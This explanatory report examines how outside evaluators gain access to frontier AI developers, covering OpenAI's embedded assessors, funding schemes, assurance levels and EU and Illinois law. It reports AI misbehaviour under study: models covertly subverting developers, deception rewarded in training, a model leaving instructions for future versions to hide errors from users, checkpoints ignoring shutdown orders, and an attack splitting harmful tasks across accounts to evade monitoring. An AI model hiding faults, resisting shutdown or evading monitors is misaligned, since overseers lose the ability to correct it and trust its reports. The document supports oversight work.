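On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors for the first phase of a larger programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may receive checkpoints and source code, the data used for training and tests, access to monitoring systems and internal documents, and time with the staff who did the work. Each assessor gets what OpenAI and the assessor agree that its evaluation needs. The four have quite different jobs:

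- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. It will look in particular for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.
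- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their main training.
- Goodfire will place researchers at OpenAI who analyse the internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training runs.

METR has considerable freedom within its one training run. It can query checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts during training and testing, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. It also sets its own priorities and can change them as it learns more. For the shutdown question, METR could find the earliest checkpoint that ignored an order to stop, then check what training had rewarded just before. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitoring system.

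Goodfire's work is harder to describe as outside evaluation. OpenAI says Goodfire's assessments are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is accurate, the refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public little assurance about them, because OpenAI's researchers can learn of a fault and fix it without having to tell anyone else.

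### What Apollo can see and say

Apollo's part of the programme is the best documented. If its six people all work full time, they will put in a total of about 500 working days over the four months, compared with a total of 18 for the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

Apollo uses the word "subversion" for a model's covert work against its developers' intentions, and it will assess four claims:

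1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

The evidence for one claim can depend on whether another is true. Suppose Apollo searches the records of internal use and finds no attempts at subversion. This is good news only if subversive reasoning would have been detectable, because otherwise the search would have missed the attempts that mattered.

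Apollo can test whether training encourages deception more directly than earlier evaluators could. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, along with the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the reward for each attempt and any available reasoning. It can therefore look for attempts in which a model deceived its overseers and received a high reward, which would be direct evidence that training encouraged the deception. It can also query intermediate checkpoints to see whether the deception then became more common. OpenAI has already published one worrying example, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

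Apollo seems to have had a large part in designing the assessment. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists a post from November 8, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, on four claims about scheming that every safety case (a developer's structured argument that a model is safe enough) must make. The entry calls for "persistent, deep access" to verify them. Apollo's access at OpenAI is deep but not persistent. It covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. The choice of period can matter a lot, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation.

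Apollo also has a commercial interest in monitoring, because it offers Watcher, a product that monitors AI agents for dangerous behaviour. A finding that OpenAI's monitoring was weak would help advertise such products, and what Apollo's staff learn about that monitoring could help them build one. This does not mean that Apollo will act improperly, but it gives OpenAI a reason for caution that it would not have with METR.

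OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio explains. Some invented numbers show how much this could hide. Suppose that 500 people work on training and safety, that five of them know about a failed shutdown test, and that the company approves 25 of the 500 at random. The chance that the list includes at least one of the five is

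1 − (475/500 × 474/499 × 473/498 × 472/497 × 471/496),

or about 23%. With 100 people on the list it would be about 67%. OpenAI will not choose at random, of course. It may pick the people closest to the work, who are more likely to know, or people it trusts to be discreet. The five could also come forward themselves, but OpenAI would hear about it before they had said much. After the dismissals in October, some employees would probably rather keep quiet. METR had asked developers for private interviews, and these terms do not provide them for anyone outside the list.

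Publishing what an employee says is harder still. Apollo cannot use information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes the finding independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off the shutdown test for a month because it slowed training. Apollo could check the evaluation results for a missing month and, if it found one, report the gap without OpenAI's attestation. If that month fell outside the agreed period, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm what she said. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer said.

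The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest misunderstandings, which are risks when outsiders rely on casual conversations. But Apollo reveals what it has heard when it asks OpenAI for an attestation. With a short list of approved staff, managers might easily guess who said it.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. Each will include its methods, its limitations and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. This is a clear improvement on the summer placement, when METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions on their own.

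The ban on hiding bad news will be hard to enforce, because a damaging finding about a training run will nearly always contain something confidential about how OpenAI trains its models. If Apollo and OpenAI disagree about why OpenAI redacted something, Apollo's best protection is its right to describe the redaction's effect. OpenAI might release some of the evidence rather than leave a sentence as alarming as "We found evidence of subversion, but cannot show it" in a report.

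### The terms side by side

The table compares the four arrangements with the clearest terms. The developer chose the evaluator in all of them.

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, under METR's general policy | Not stated | None, under METR's general policy | Not stated; Apollo generally asks for the market rate |
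| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Narrow review of one chapter of a risk report | Checkpoints and records of one large training run | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff contact | Staff may share as with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Not stated | Not stated | People OpenAI has approved; OpenAI must know about others |
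| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | Needs Anthropic's approval | Not stated | Own conclusions; OpenAI may redact evidence, and Apollo may explain the effect |
| End | Not stated | After the review, when Anthropic may widen access | First phase covers one run | After four months |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees. She values these conversations because "they tell you what you're missing." She also said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

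OpenAI's own text supports much of her criticism. It offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to the needs of each evaluation. Employees don't usually need permission to talk to colleagues about their work, and they can stumble on problems outside their own projects. Slack matters for the same reason. A message asking everyone to leave the shutdown test until after the launch would probably never appear in the technical documentation. (It would also sit among customer details, legal advice and personal messages, so OpenAI would have to filter what it opened up.)

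Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but he concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo the rewards and reasoning from its training runs, and to let METR search the largest runs for misbehaviour. Outsiders had almost never seen such records, and many of OpenAI's own employees may have no reason to see them. This deep access is valuable, but it covers only a few areas, and the evaluators can search thoroughly only where OpenAI has agreed to let them look.

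OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the list, and that assessors have a way to get statements from OpenAI about what they learn informally.

The reply is accurate, and a company that has never hosted outsiders for months at a time may reasonably want to start small. But the reply doesn't explain why the pilot fell short of the pledge. Altman promised employee-like access without waiting for a standard, and Anthropic gave METR something much closer to it a month earlier, also without a standard. OpenAI also had proposals to work from, since METR had published its terms in October and Apollo had published its principles for embedded evaluations on November 3. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step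 towards broader rights, so the next phase will be a better test of whether OpenAI meant what Altman said.

### Resident examiners in banks

Anthropic compares METR's placement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot dangers before they reach the public. The daily work is probably quite similar, since both groups read internal documents, question the people who manage risk, and try to judge whether the company's controls work.

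METR has much less power over Anthropic than a bank examiner has over a bank. The examiner works for a public authority that can legally demand records, order changes and impose penalties, and the bank cannot pick a friendlier examiner or dismiss the one it has. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. If METR discovered that the monitoring of internal agents had failed for a month, it could tell the public, but it could not order Anthropic to fix the monitoring by a certain date, as a bank supervisor could after an equivalent failure.

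Krell thinks the comparison is also unfavorable to Anthropic for practical reasons. Large banks have teams of resident examiners who rotate and can draw on decades of experience with the process. Anthropic has six people in that role, and they have no precedent to follow.

METR has an advantage over bank examiners because it can publish its findings. Bank supervisors normally keep their examination reports confidential, partly because a bad report could start a run on the bank, so depositors have to trust that the authority will act. METR cannot act on its findings itself, but readers will see at least part of its reasoning. Government employment does not guarantee that evaluators can report frankly, since the White House told CAISI to stop publishing. A system closer to bank supervision would give evaluators a legal right to enter companies and an authority willing to act on their reports,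 while keeping METR's freedom to publish them.

### Understanding and sympathy

An evaluator who spends months inside a company will almost certainly understand it better. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, corrected an important mistake only on their third visit. Someone who sees the same engineers every day can learn which documents are out of date and which safeguards people routinely bypass.

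Nobody has measured whether closeness makes AI evaluators lenient, so there is less direct evidence for this. Research on accountants suggests that it does, and METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations affected its judgement even during short visits. It would be surprising if months in the same office had no effect. For example, an engineer who has been helpful all week may explain that a failed safeguard was an honest mistake. The explanation may be true, and the evaluator should take it into account, but the engineer's kindness also makes it much harder for the evaluator to write harsh criticism.

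Outsiders cannot easily tell the two effects apart, since both can make a report milder. An evaluator might drop a criticism because a conversation showed that it was wrong, or because the conversation was friendly. One remedy is for evaluators to write down provisional findings before discussing them with the developer's staff, and later publish how many they dropped and why. METR did part of this in its 2025 review of Anthropic by disclosing how many issues an earlier draft had listed. Colleagues who have never met the staff could also check the conclusions against the evidence, if the developer's confidentiality rules let them see enough of it.

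Developers and evaluators could also rotate staff, as bank supervisors do, but they would lose some of the knowledge that made the placement worthwhile. Another difficulty is that embedded staff may hope to be hired by the company they assess. Four months at OpenAI can serve as a job interview, even for an evaluator who did not plan it that way. A cooling-off period, during which embedded staff may not join that company, would help. Developers might want a different restriction, to stop the same people from taking what they know to a competitor. That would be expensive for METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the six people at Anthropic could not work on OpenAI's models for a year afterwards, METR would need a second team with the same rare skills.

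## Which standards and funding schemes have been proposed to secure independence?

METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI are private agreements, and either company could offer the next evaluator worse terms. Several groups have proposed common rules instead. A developer can influence an evaluator by paying it, choosing it, deciding what it sees or controlling what it publishes. Most of the proposals would remove only one or two of these powers, so securing independence would require combining them.

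### A fund that developers pay into

In a July 2025 article in Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund. Leading developers would contribute a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, and the fund would choose and pay the evaluators. The largest companies would each contribute $10 million to $50 million, roughly what a big American company pays its financial auditors.

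Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund run by an independent non-profit, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would decide who qualifies as an evaluator, approve methods, and rotate evaluators so that none stays with one developer for too long. Evaluators could report attempted interference through a protected channel. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money.

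Suppose, with invented figures, that five developers join.

| Developer | Capital spending on AI | Contribution at 0.05% | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 billion | $50 million | 42% |
| B | $60 billion | $30 million | 25% |
| C | $40 billion | $20 million | 17% |
| D | $20 billion | $10 million | 8% |
| E | $20 billion | $10 million | 8% |

Developer C is about to release a model, and the fund wants to know whether the model accepts shutdown. Four evaluators submit plans. The fund excludes one because it sells consulting to C, and another because it has never tested agents on long tasks. The fund picks one of the remaining two by rotation and pays that evaluator $1 million in three instalments, one each when the evaluator has collected its data, hands over its evidence, and submits its report. C cannot withhold the money if it dislikes the findings.

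*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* sets out a detailed design for a fund that would select evaluators. The fund would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. A developer could object to the chosen evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.

If developer A dislikes a report about its own model and leaves, the fund loses $50 million of its $120 million a year. If the others make up the difference, each has to pay about 1.7 times as much. B's bill rises from $30 million to $51 million, which gives B a reason to leave too. If the others don't pay more, the fund has to cancel work. A reserve of $60 million would replace A's contribution for about 14 months. But even with a full reserve, A could stop letting the fund's evaluators test its models.

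A could have influence without leaving, because the fund would depend on it for money even though the evaluators no longer did. An administrator who knows that 42% of the budget comes from A might hesitate to send it the strictest evaluator. Equal contributions would cut A's share to 20%, but D and E would then pay $24 million each instead of $10 million. The formula also favours developers that rent their computers, since they have much lower capital spending than those that build data centres. Such a developer could pay very little while training very powerful models.

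*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a fund that developers would have to pay into in advance. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern it, and a public body would approve its budget and fees. The fund would also set aside money for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the contributors nor the original evaluator could veto that work. These rules would prevent a developer from leaving the fund, but a legislature would have to pass them.

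Two American precedents show that a government can make an industry pay for oversight, but they are only partly relevant. Listed companies must by law pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor. Drug companies pay fees that fund the US government's review of their clinical trials, but they still run the trials themselves. The Gujarat trial is better evidence for the rest of the design, since auditors there reported more honestly when they were paid from a central pool, assigned at random and subject to back-checks.

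A voluntary fund could be more secure if its members paid several years' money at the start. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts. Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust from which it could not take the money back. A board member's contract can end early only if a separate group of trustees agrees. The board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. On the same terms, developer A would have to pay $300 million on joining. If it left, the fund would lose no money until the six years ran out, but a company asked for that much might never join.

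### Paying without choosing

Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested pooled funding and a simpler rule, that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Under that rule, another body would choose the evaluator and bill the developer. This would cost little more than the evaluation itself, because nobody would have to collect and manage a large sum. Britain's financial regulator can already make a firm pay for an outside review and can choose the reviewer, though it sometimes lets the firm choose.

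The other body would also have to set the fee, because a developer that negotiated it could offer a strict evaluator too little to do the job properly. Where only one organisation can test a certain risk, the other body would have no real choice of evaluator either. But that organisation would at least know that it could not lose the next assignment because of its report, as long as the developer had to give it access.

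An easier reform is to stop fees from depending on results. This costs nothing, and OpenAI and Apollo already say they do it. *Key Institutional Considerations* adds that evaluators should not earn more for finding more faults either, since a bounty would reward exaggeration. Evaluators paid a fixed fee may still hope to be hired again, so the paper also proposes that an oversight body inspect a sample of finished evaluations, partly chosen at random, and that its findings influence who gets future work. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. This resembles the accuracy payments in Gujarat, though an inspector of AI evaluations would often have to judge a method rather than compare two readings.

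### Insurers and grants

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and think insurers deserve particular attention. An insurer that covers a developer against claims would lose money if it underestimated the risk, so it would want an accurate report more than a flattering one. It could choose and pay the evaluator, then charge the developer a higher premium if the evaluator found that a model resisted shutdown.

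But insurers care about losses they might have to pay for, so they have little reason to investigate the harm a model could cause unless the law holds its developer responsible. Koivula and Tlaie also point out that AI risks can be global, unlike the local accidents that car insurers deal with. An insurer might not investigate a risk that would bankrupt it many times over much more carefully than one that would bankrupt it once.

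Brundage and colleagues did not recommend any one payment scheme, because evidence for the alternatives is limited, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. In November, *Key Institutional Considerations* noted that many of the bodies its plan requires, including the fund's administrator, did not yet exist or had no mandate for the job.

Grants already pay for much of the field, and they need no new institution. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats grant money as under the evaluator's control, because the donor cannot withdraw it during the funded period, and free credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. The distinction is useful, but an evaluator in the last year of a three-year grant has less control than it implies, because they also have to think about renewal.

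*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to develop evaluations: governments can write them alone, governments can work with contractors, outside organisations can write them with grants, or AI companies can write their own. A grant could pay a group to write 200 shutdown scenarios, but it would not give the group an unreleased model to run them on. The paper recommends brokers to bring evaluators and companies together, but brokers could not force companies to give access.

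Funding schemes can also mix public and private money. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives funds from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate committees oversee and review its research, independently of the sponsors and each other. A similar institute for AI could survive the loss of one developer's funding more easily than a purely private fund could, though CAISI's experience shows that a government can also be a difficult sponsor.

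### The evaluators' own standard

In December 2025 eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum: Transluce, METR, RAND, AVERI, SecureBio, Princeton's HAL group, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs. Their first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. SecureBio, which helped write it, describes how it meets the conditions:

- **Access and resources.** It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, and another without safeguards. If its access was insufficient, its public report has to state this.
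- **Conflicts of interest.** Its pay never depends on the results. It discloses who funded the work and any other conflict.
- **Autonomy.** It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its reports.
- **Transparency.** It publishes its results, the settings it used and the length of its access.
- **Sensitive information.** It removes dangerous details and protected intellectual property, but a developer cannot have results removed because they are unfavourable. It tells readers whether any removal affects the conclusions.

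*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that AEF-1 requires evaluators to be able to send the model open-ended queries, and that ideally they should also have access to its internal workings. They must also have enough time, and enough computing power to explore unexpected results. Under AEF-1, people should not take part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it.

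SecureBio has adopted the standard for all its model assessments and goes further in some ways. It publishes its own report alongside the developer's when the results can safely be public, so that nobody can take its findings out of context. It also gives developers overall scores instead of results for individual tasks, which makes it harder to train a model for those tasks.

AEF-1 binds only the evaluators that adopt it. A developer can still decline SecureBio's request for a model without safeguards, or give it less time than it asks for. SecureBio asked for a month with OpenAI's Astra and got four business days. The publication rule is also hard to keep, since SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in the company's risk report. SecureBio may regard reviewing a risk report as different from assessing a model, but if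 it doesn't, the approval requirement is difficult to reconcile with control over its own reports.

Evaluators wrote AEF-1, so it probably suits their interests. It calls for developers to give evaluators more access, which every evaluator wants. Its rules on money are milder. An evaluator may apparently take fees from the company it is testing if it discloses them and they don't depend on the results. A ban on all such fees would have threatened some evaluators' income.

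Developers also write guidance. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) sets out how its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate", and the companies decide when that is. Often, only the people who stand to gain most from a rule know enough to write it. Brundage and colleagues propose that a non-profit oversee the auditors and that the government give final approval to the non-profit's standards. The industry would still have influence, but a lenient rule would need approval from someone who did not profit from it.

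### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues devised four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers judge how much to trust an evaluator's report that it found no serious problem. An evaluator might report this after three weeks of sending queries or after three years inside a company. A level describes how certain the auditor is, so a high level could accompany a finding that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain.

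| Level | Length and access | Independence | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, chain of thought, some documents, interviews with key staff | Ordinary disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; some access to internal workings, samples of training logs, full safety documents, interviews across the company | Accredited auditors with several sources of income, cooling-off periods and disclosed terms | About $1 million or more |
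| AAL-3, high | Several years; complete access to models, and the right to examine any system or decision | Several accredited auditors, whom someone other than the developer pays; an oversight body reads the unredacted reports | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; records that reveal tampering, and inspections at short notice | Separately selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

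For the shutdown question, an AAL-1 auditor could report that the model obeyed in the auditor's own tests, but would otherwise rely mostly on what the company said. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun some of the company's shutdown tests and check whether it had published only the best results. At AAL-3, the auditor should also notice if the company was training another, undisclosed model. An AAL-4 conclusion should hold even if the company was trying to deceive the auditors, which is why Brundage and colleagues think it might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

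They recommend AAL-1 for all developers of advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 if large investments began soon. METR's placement at Anthropic already provides much of the access that AAL-2 requires. But AAL-2 also requires accredited auditors, and in November *Key Institutional Considerations* found that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit AI evaluators existed. AAL-3 requires someone other than the developer to pay, so the highest levels depend on the funding reforms as well as on better technology.

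Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid relying on any one client for much of their income. Other professions often limit a single client's share to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator that earned all its income from developers in equal amounts would need ten clients to meet the 10% limit and seven to meet the 15% limit. It might never find that many, because so few companies build the most advanced models. It could take on other kinds of work or accept more donations. Brundage and colleagues also consider a higher limit.

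Their rule on shares is looser than AEF-1's. The lead auditor may not directly own shares in the company, but other team members may if they disclose it. Many of the people who understand these models best used to work at a developer and still hold its shares, which can be hard to sell at short notice if the company is private. Excluding everyone who holds shares might leave too few qualified auditors.

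The looser rule is risky because a specialist with millions of dollars in OpenAI shares could do the most important part of an OpenAI audit while someone else signed the report. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could become a front in this way, and they suggest giving recent employees narrow technical jobs instead of control over the conclusions. The stricter rule may exclude fewer people than it seems to, since someone with shares in OpenAI can still evaluate Google. It would matter most for audits of a person's former employer, which is unfortunately the company that person knows best.

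### Testing without an invitation

An outside researcher can test a released model without asking the developer, but the terms of use may forbid the researcher's methods. An automated filter cannot distinguish a researcher from a criminal when either tries to make a model produce instructions for a weapon. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who called in 2024 for a "safe harbour" to protect researchers from losing access or facing legal threats.

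The 2024 paper "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that developers make two promises to researchers who test in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. The legal promise is not to sue them. The technical promise is not to suspend their accounts, with an independent review if a researcher and a company disagree. When the paper came out, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already offered some legal protection for security research. But Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith, so researchers could find out only after testing whether they were protected.

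Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where many speakers supported legal protections for outside evaluators. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing protections for testing software need to explicitly cover AI risks such as bias and discrimination. Without that change, someone who showed that a model breaks into a database might have more protection than someone who showed that it rejects job applicants by race.

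A safe harbour has an advantage over invited access for some tests. Brundage and colleagues describe an attack that splits a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. To learn whether the developer would notice, a researcher has to look like an ordinary customer. If the company has given the researcher special accounts, its monitoring may treat them differently, in which case the researcher would learn very little.

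The main danger is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only those who follow established good practice, and would make sure someone remains liable for any real damage. A developer would have to spend some staff time checking applicants and hearing appeals, but it wouldn't have to share any secrets.

None of this gives researchers access to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards, because the public can't open accounts for them and a promise not to close accounts therefore doesn't help. With a safe harbour, the shutdown group could use aggressive tricks on a public model and publish the results, but it could only start testing after the release and couldn't see how the model learned to obey or resist.

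### When a developer withholds something

Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against the company. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a milder rule that makes "insufficient evidence" a valid finding, so a company cannot pass by hiding its records. For example, a group testing shutdown behavior might write, "We could not establish whether the model accepts shutdown, because the company did not show us its training records."

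This gives a developer a reason to share the records even if no law requires it, but only if the evaluator is willing to publish the finding and customers, investors or officials would take it seriously. Some refusals will be justified. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes sending disputes to an arbitrator who could make binding decisions. The arbitrator would ask what the evaluation needs, so a developer could protect a trade secret without looking guilty.

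The proposals differ more on publication. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct mistakes in a draft, keep a record of their objections, and put those objections in the final report where appropriate. The company's board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full text, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes sending full findings to the company, the oversight body, regulators and courts. The public would receive a statement of assurance and anonymized findings combined from several evaluations. This suits a system in which an authority acts on the full findings, but it might leave the public knowing less than it does now. METR already publishes criticisms of Anthropic by name, whereas readers of the combined findings could not tell which company's monitoring had failed.

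A much cheaper reform is to make evaluators describe their working conditions in a standard way. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template that covers how the evaluator was chosen and paid, its conflicts of interest, its level of access, and the time, computing and money it had. Readers who saw that an evaluator had four business days would know to be cautious about a reassuring result, but the disclosure wouldn't give the evaluator more time.

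### Enough people, and control over the model

Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of advanced AI, including those at government institutes. The hypothetical fund could pay for 120 audits a year at $1 million each. If each audit took eight people four months, the fund would need 320 full-time staff, which is about the whole field. Much of the money would go unspent for lack of people to hire. Developers, evaluators and governments would also compete for the same specialists and push up their pay.

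The fund could train people and help new evaluators start, and *Key Institutional Considerations* sets aside part of the budget for this. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large accounting or consulting firms team up with specialists. These firms have thousands of staff who know how to check whether a company follows its own rules, but many of the firms also want to sell consulting to AI developers. *Key Institutional Considerations* would bar evaluators from advising the companies they evaluate or fixing the problems they find, which would prevent a conflict of interest but also deter some of those firms from taking part.

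In a small field, a pooled fund could itself have too much power. If it paid nearly every evaluator, a group that criticised its methods might have no other source of funding. METR and Apollo now get their money in very different ways, so the same pressure is less likely to affect both. A fund that paid for only part of the field and left room for donors and paying customers would preserve some of that variety.

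*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* sets out a demanding test for all these schemes: whether an evaluator can choose what to test without the provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue its work from one model to the next, and attack a model without risking losing access to it. A pooled fund would mainly help an evaluator continue its work. AEF-1 supports freedom to publish, and a safe harbour protects attacks on released models. But none of these schemes lets an evaluator test an unreleased model of its choice against the developer's wishes.

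The paper's evidence comes from 12 evaluation projects in Africa and three joint tests by government institutes. In one of the joint tests, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and impersonation, but there is no record that they ran the models themselves. Singapore and the UK led the testing and analysis. In the African projects, researchers who designed an evaluation but did not control the computing, funding and model access behind it had at most partial independence.

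Twelve projects are a small sample, and the paper relies on its own ratings of their independence. Most of the researchers on them were also short of computing power, which METR is not. But METR is in a similar position when it designs a test for a model it can run only with permission from Anthropic or OpenAI.

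## What do laws and official agreements require?

A legislature can force a developer to admit an evaluator it doesn't want, which no voluntary fund or standard can do. The European Union already has this power, and from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly audit. California and New York have also passed laws on advanced AI, but neither state requires an outside evaluation. A bill in Congress would require evaluations nationwide. In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with President Trump that provides for outside auditors.

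| Instrument | Must the developer admit an evaluator? | Who chooses and pays? | What access is guaranteed? | Who sees the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the European Commission decides to evaluate | The Commission | The model and its source code | The Commission, which need not publish it |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for companies that sign, with two exceptions | The developer chooses | "Adequate" access, information and time | The EU's AI Office, subject to confidentiality |
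| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer, if it wants an audit | None | The audited company |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The developer, if it wants an evaluation | None | The public sees the developer's own disclosures |
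| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Yes, every six months | The Commerce Department would license the evaluators | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
| White House Accord | Only by promise | The developer | None that anyone can enforce | Nobody has an enforceable right to it |

### The European Union

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the information it has obtained from the developer isn't enough to determine whether the developer is following the law. The office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

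The European Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate AI models, and these experts must be independent of AI developers. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the EU market.

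The EU AI Act is the only instrument already in force that takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. In the shutdown case, the AI Office could write its own scenarios, decide who runs them, and test the next model without an invitation. However, the Act's confidentiality rules cover what the Commission learns, so the public may hear little about the results. The AI Office also needs people who can do the evaluations. It already pays METR for advice, but if it appointed METR's staff as experts, they would be judging companies whose cooperation METR needs for its other work.

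At the start of December 2026, the power had existed for only four months. The year's best-documented evaluations, by METR, Apollo, SecureBio and UK AISI, all relied on agreements with developers, so they don't show how a developer would respond to a demand it could not lawfully refuse.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, developers must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer may do without outside evaluators in two cases:

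- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full risk assessment.
- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

In both cases, the developer makes the first judgement and has to justify it to the AI Office. It can rely partly on quick benchmarks to show that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one. If the benchmarks don't reveal a new tendency to resist shutdown, the developer might never invite the outside evaluators who could have found it.

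The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate testing time. METR had less time than that to test Claude Opus 5.5, as did SecureBio to test OpenAI's Astra. This suggests that developers have a lot of room to decide what "adequate" means. It does not prove that either developer broke the Code, since 20 days is only an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

After a release, developers that signed should also give some independent evaluators free access for further testing. They promise not to train on these evaluators' questions without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. That is close to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024. However, evaluators still have no easy way to check whether developers train on their questions.

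### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which makes it go significantly further than the California and New York laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

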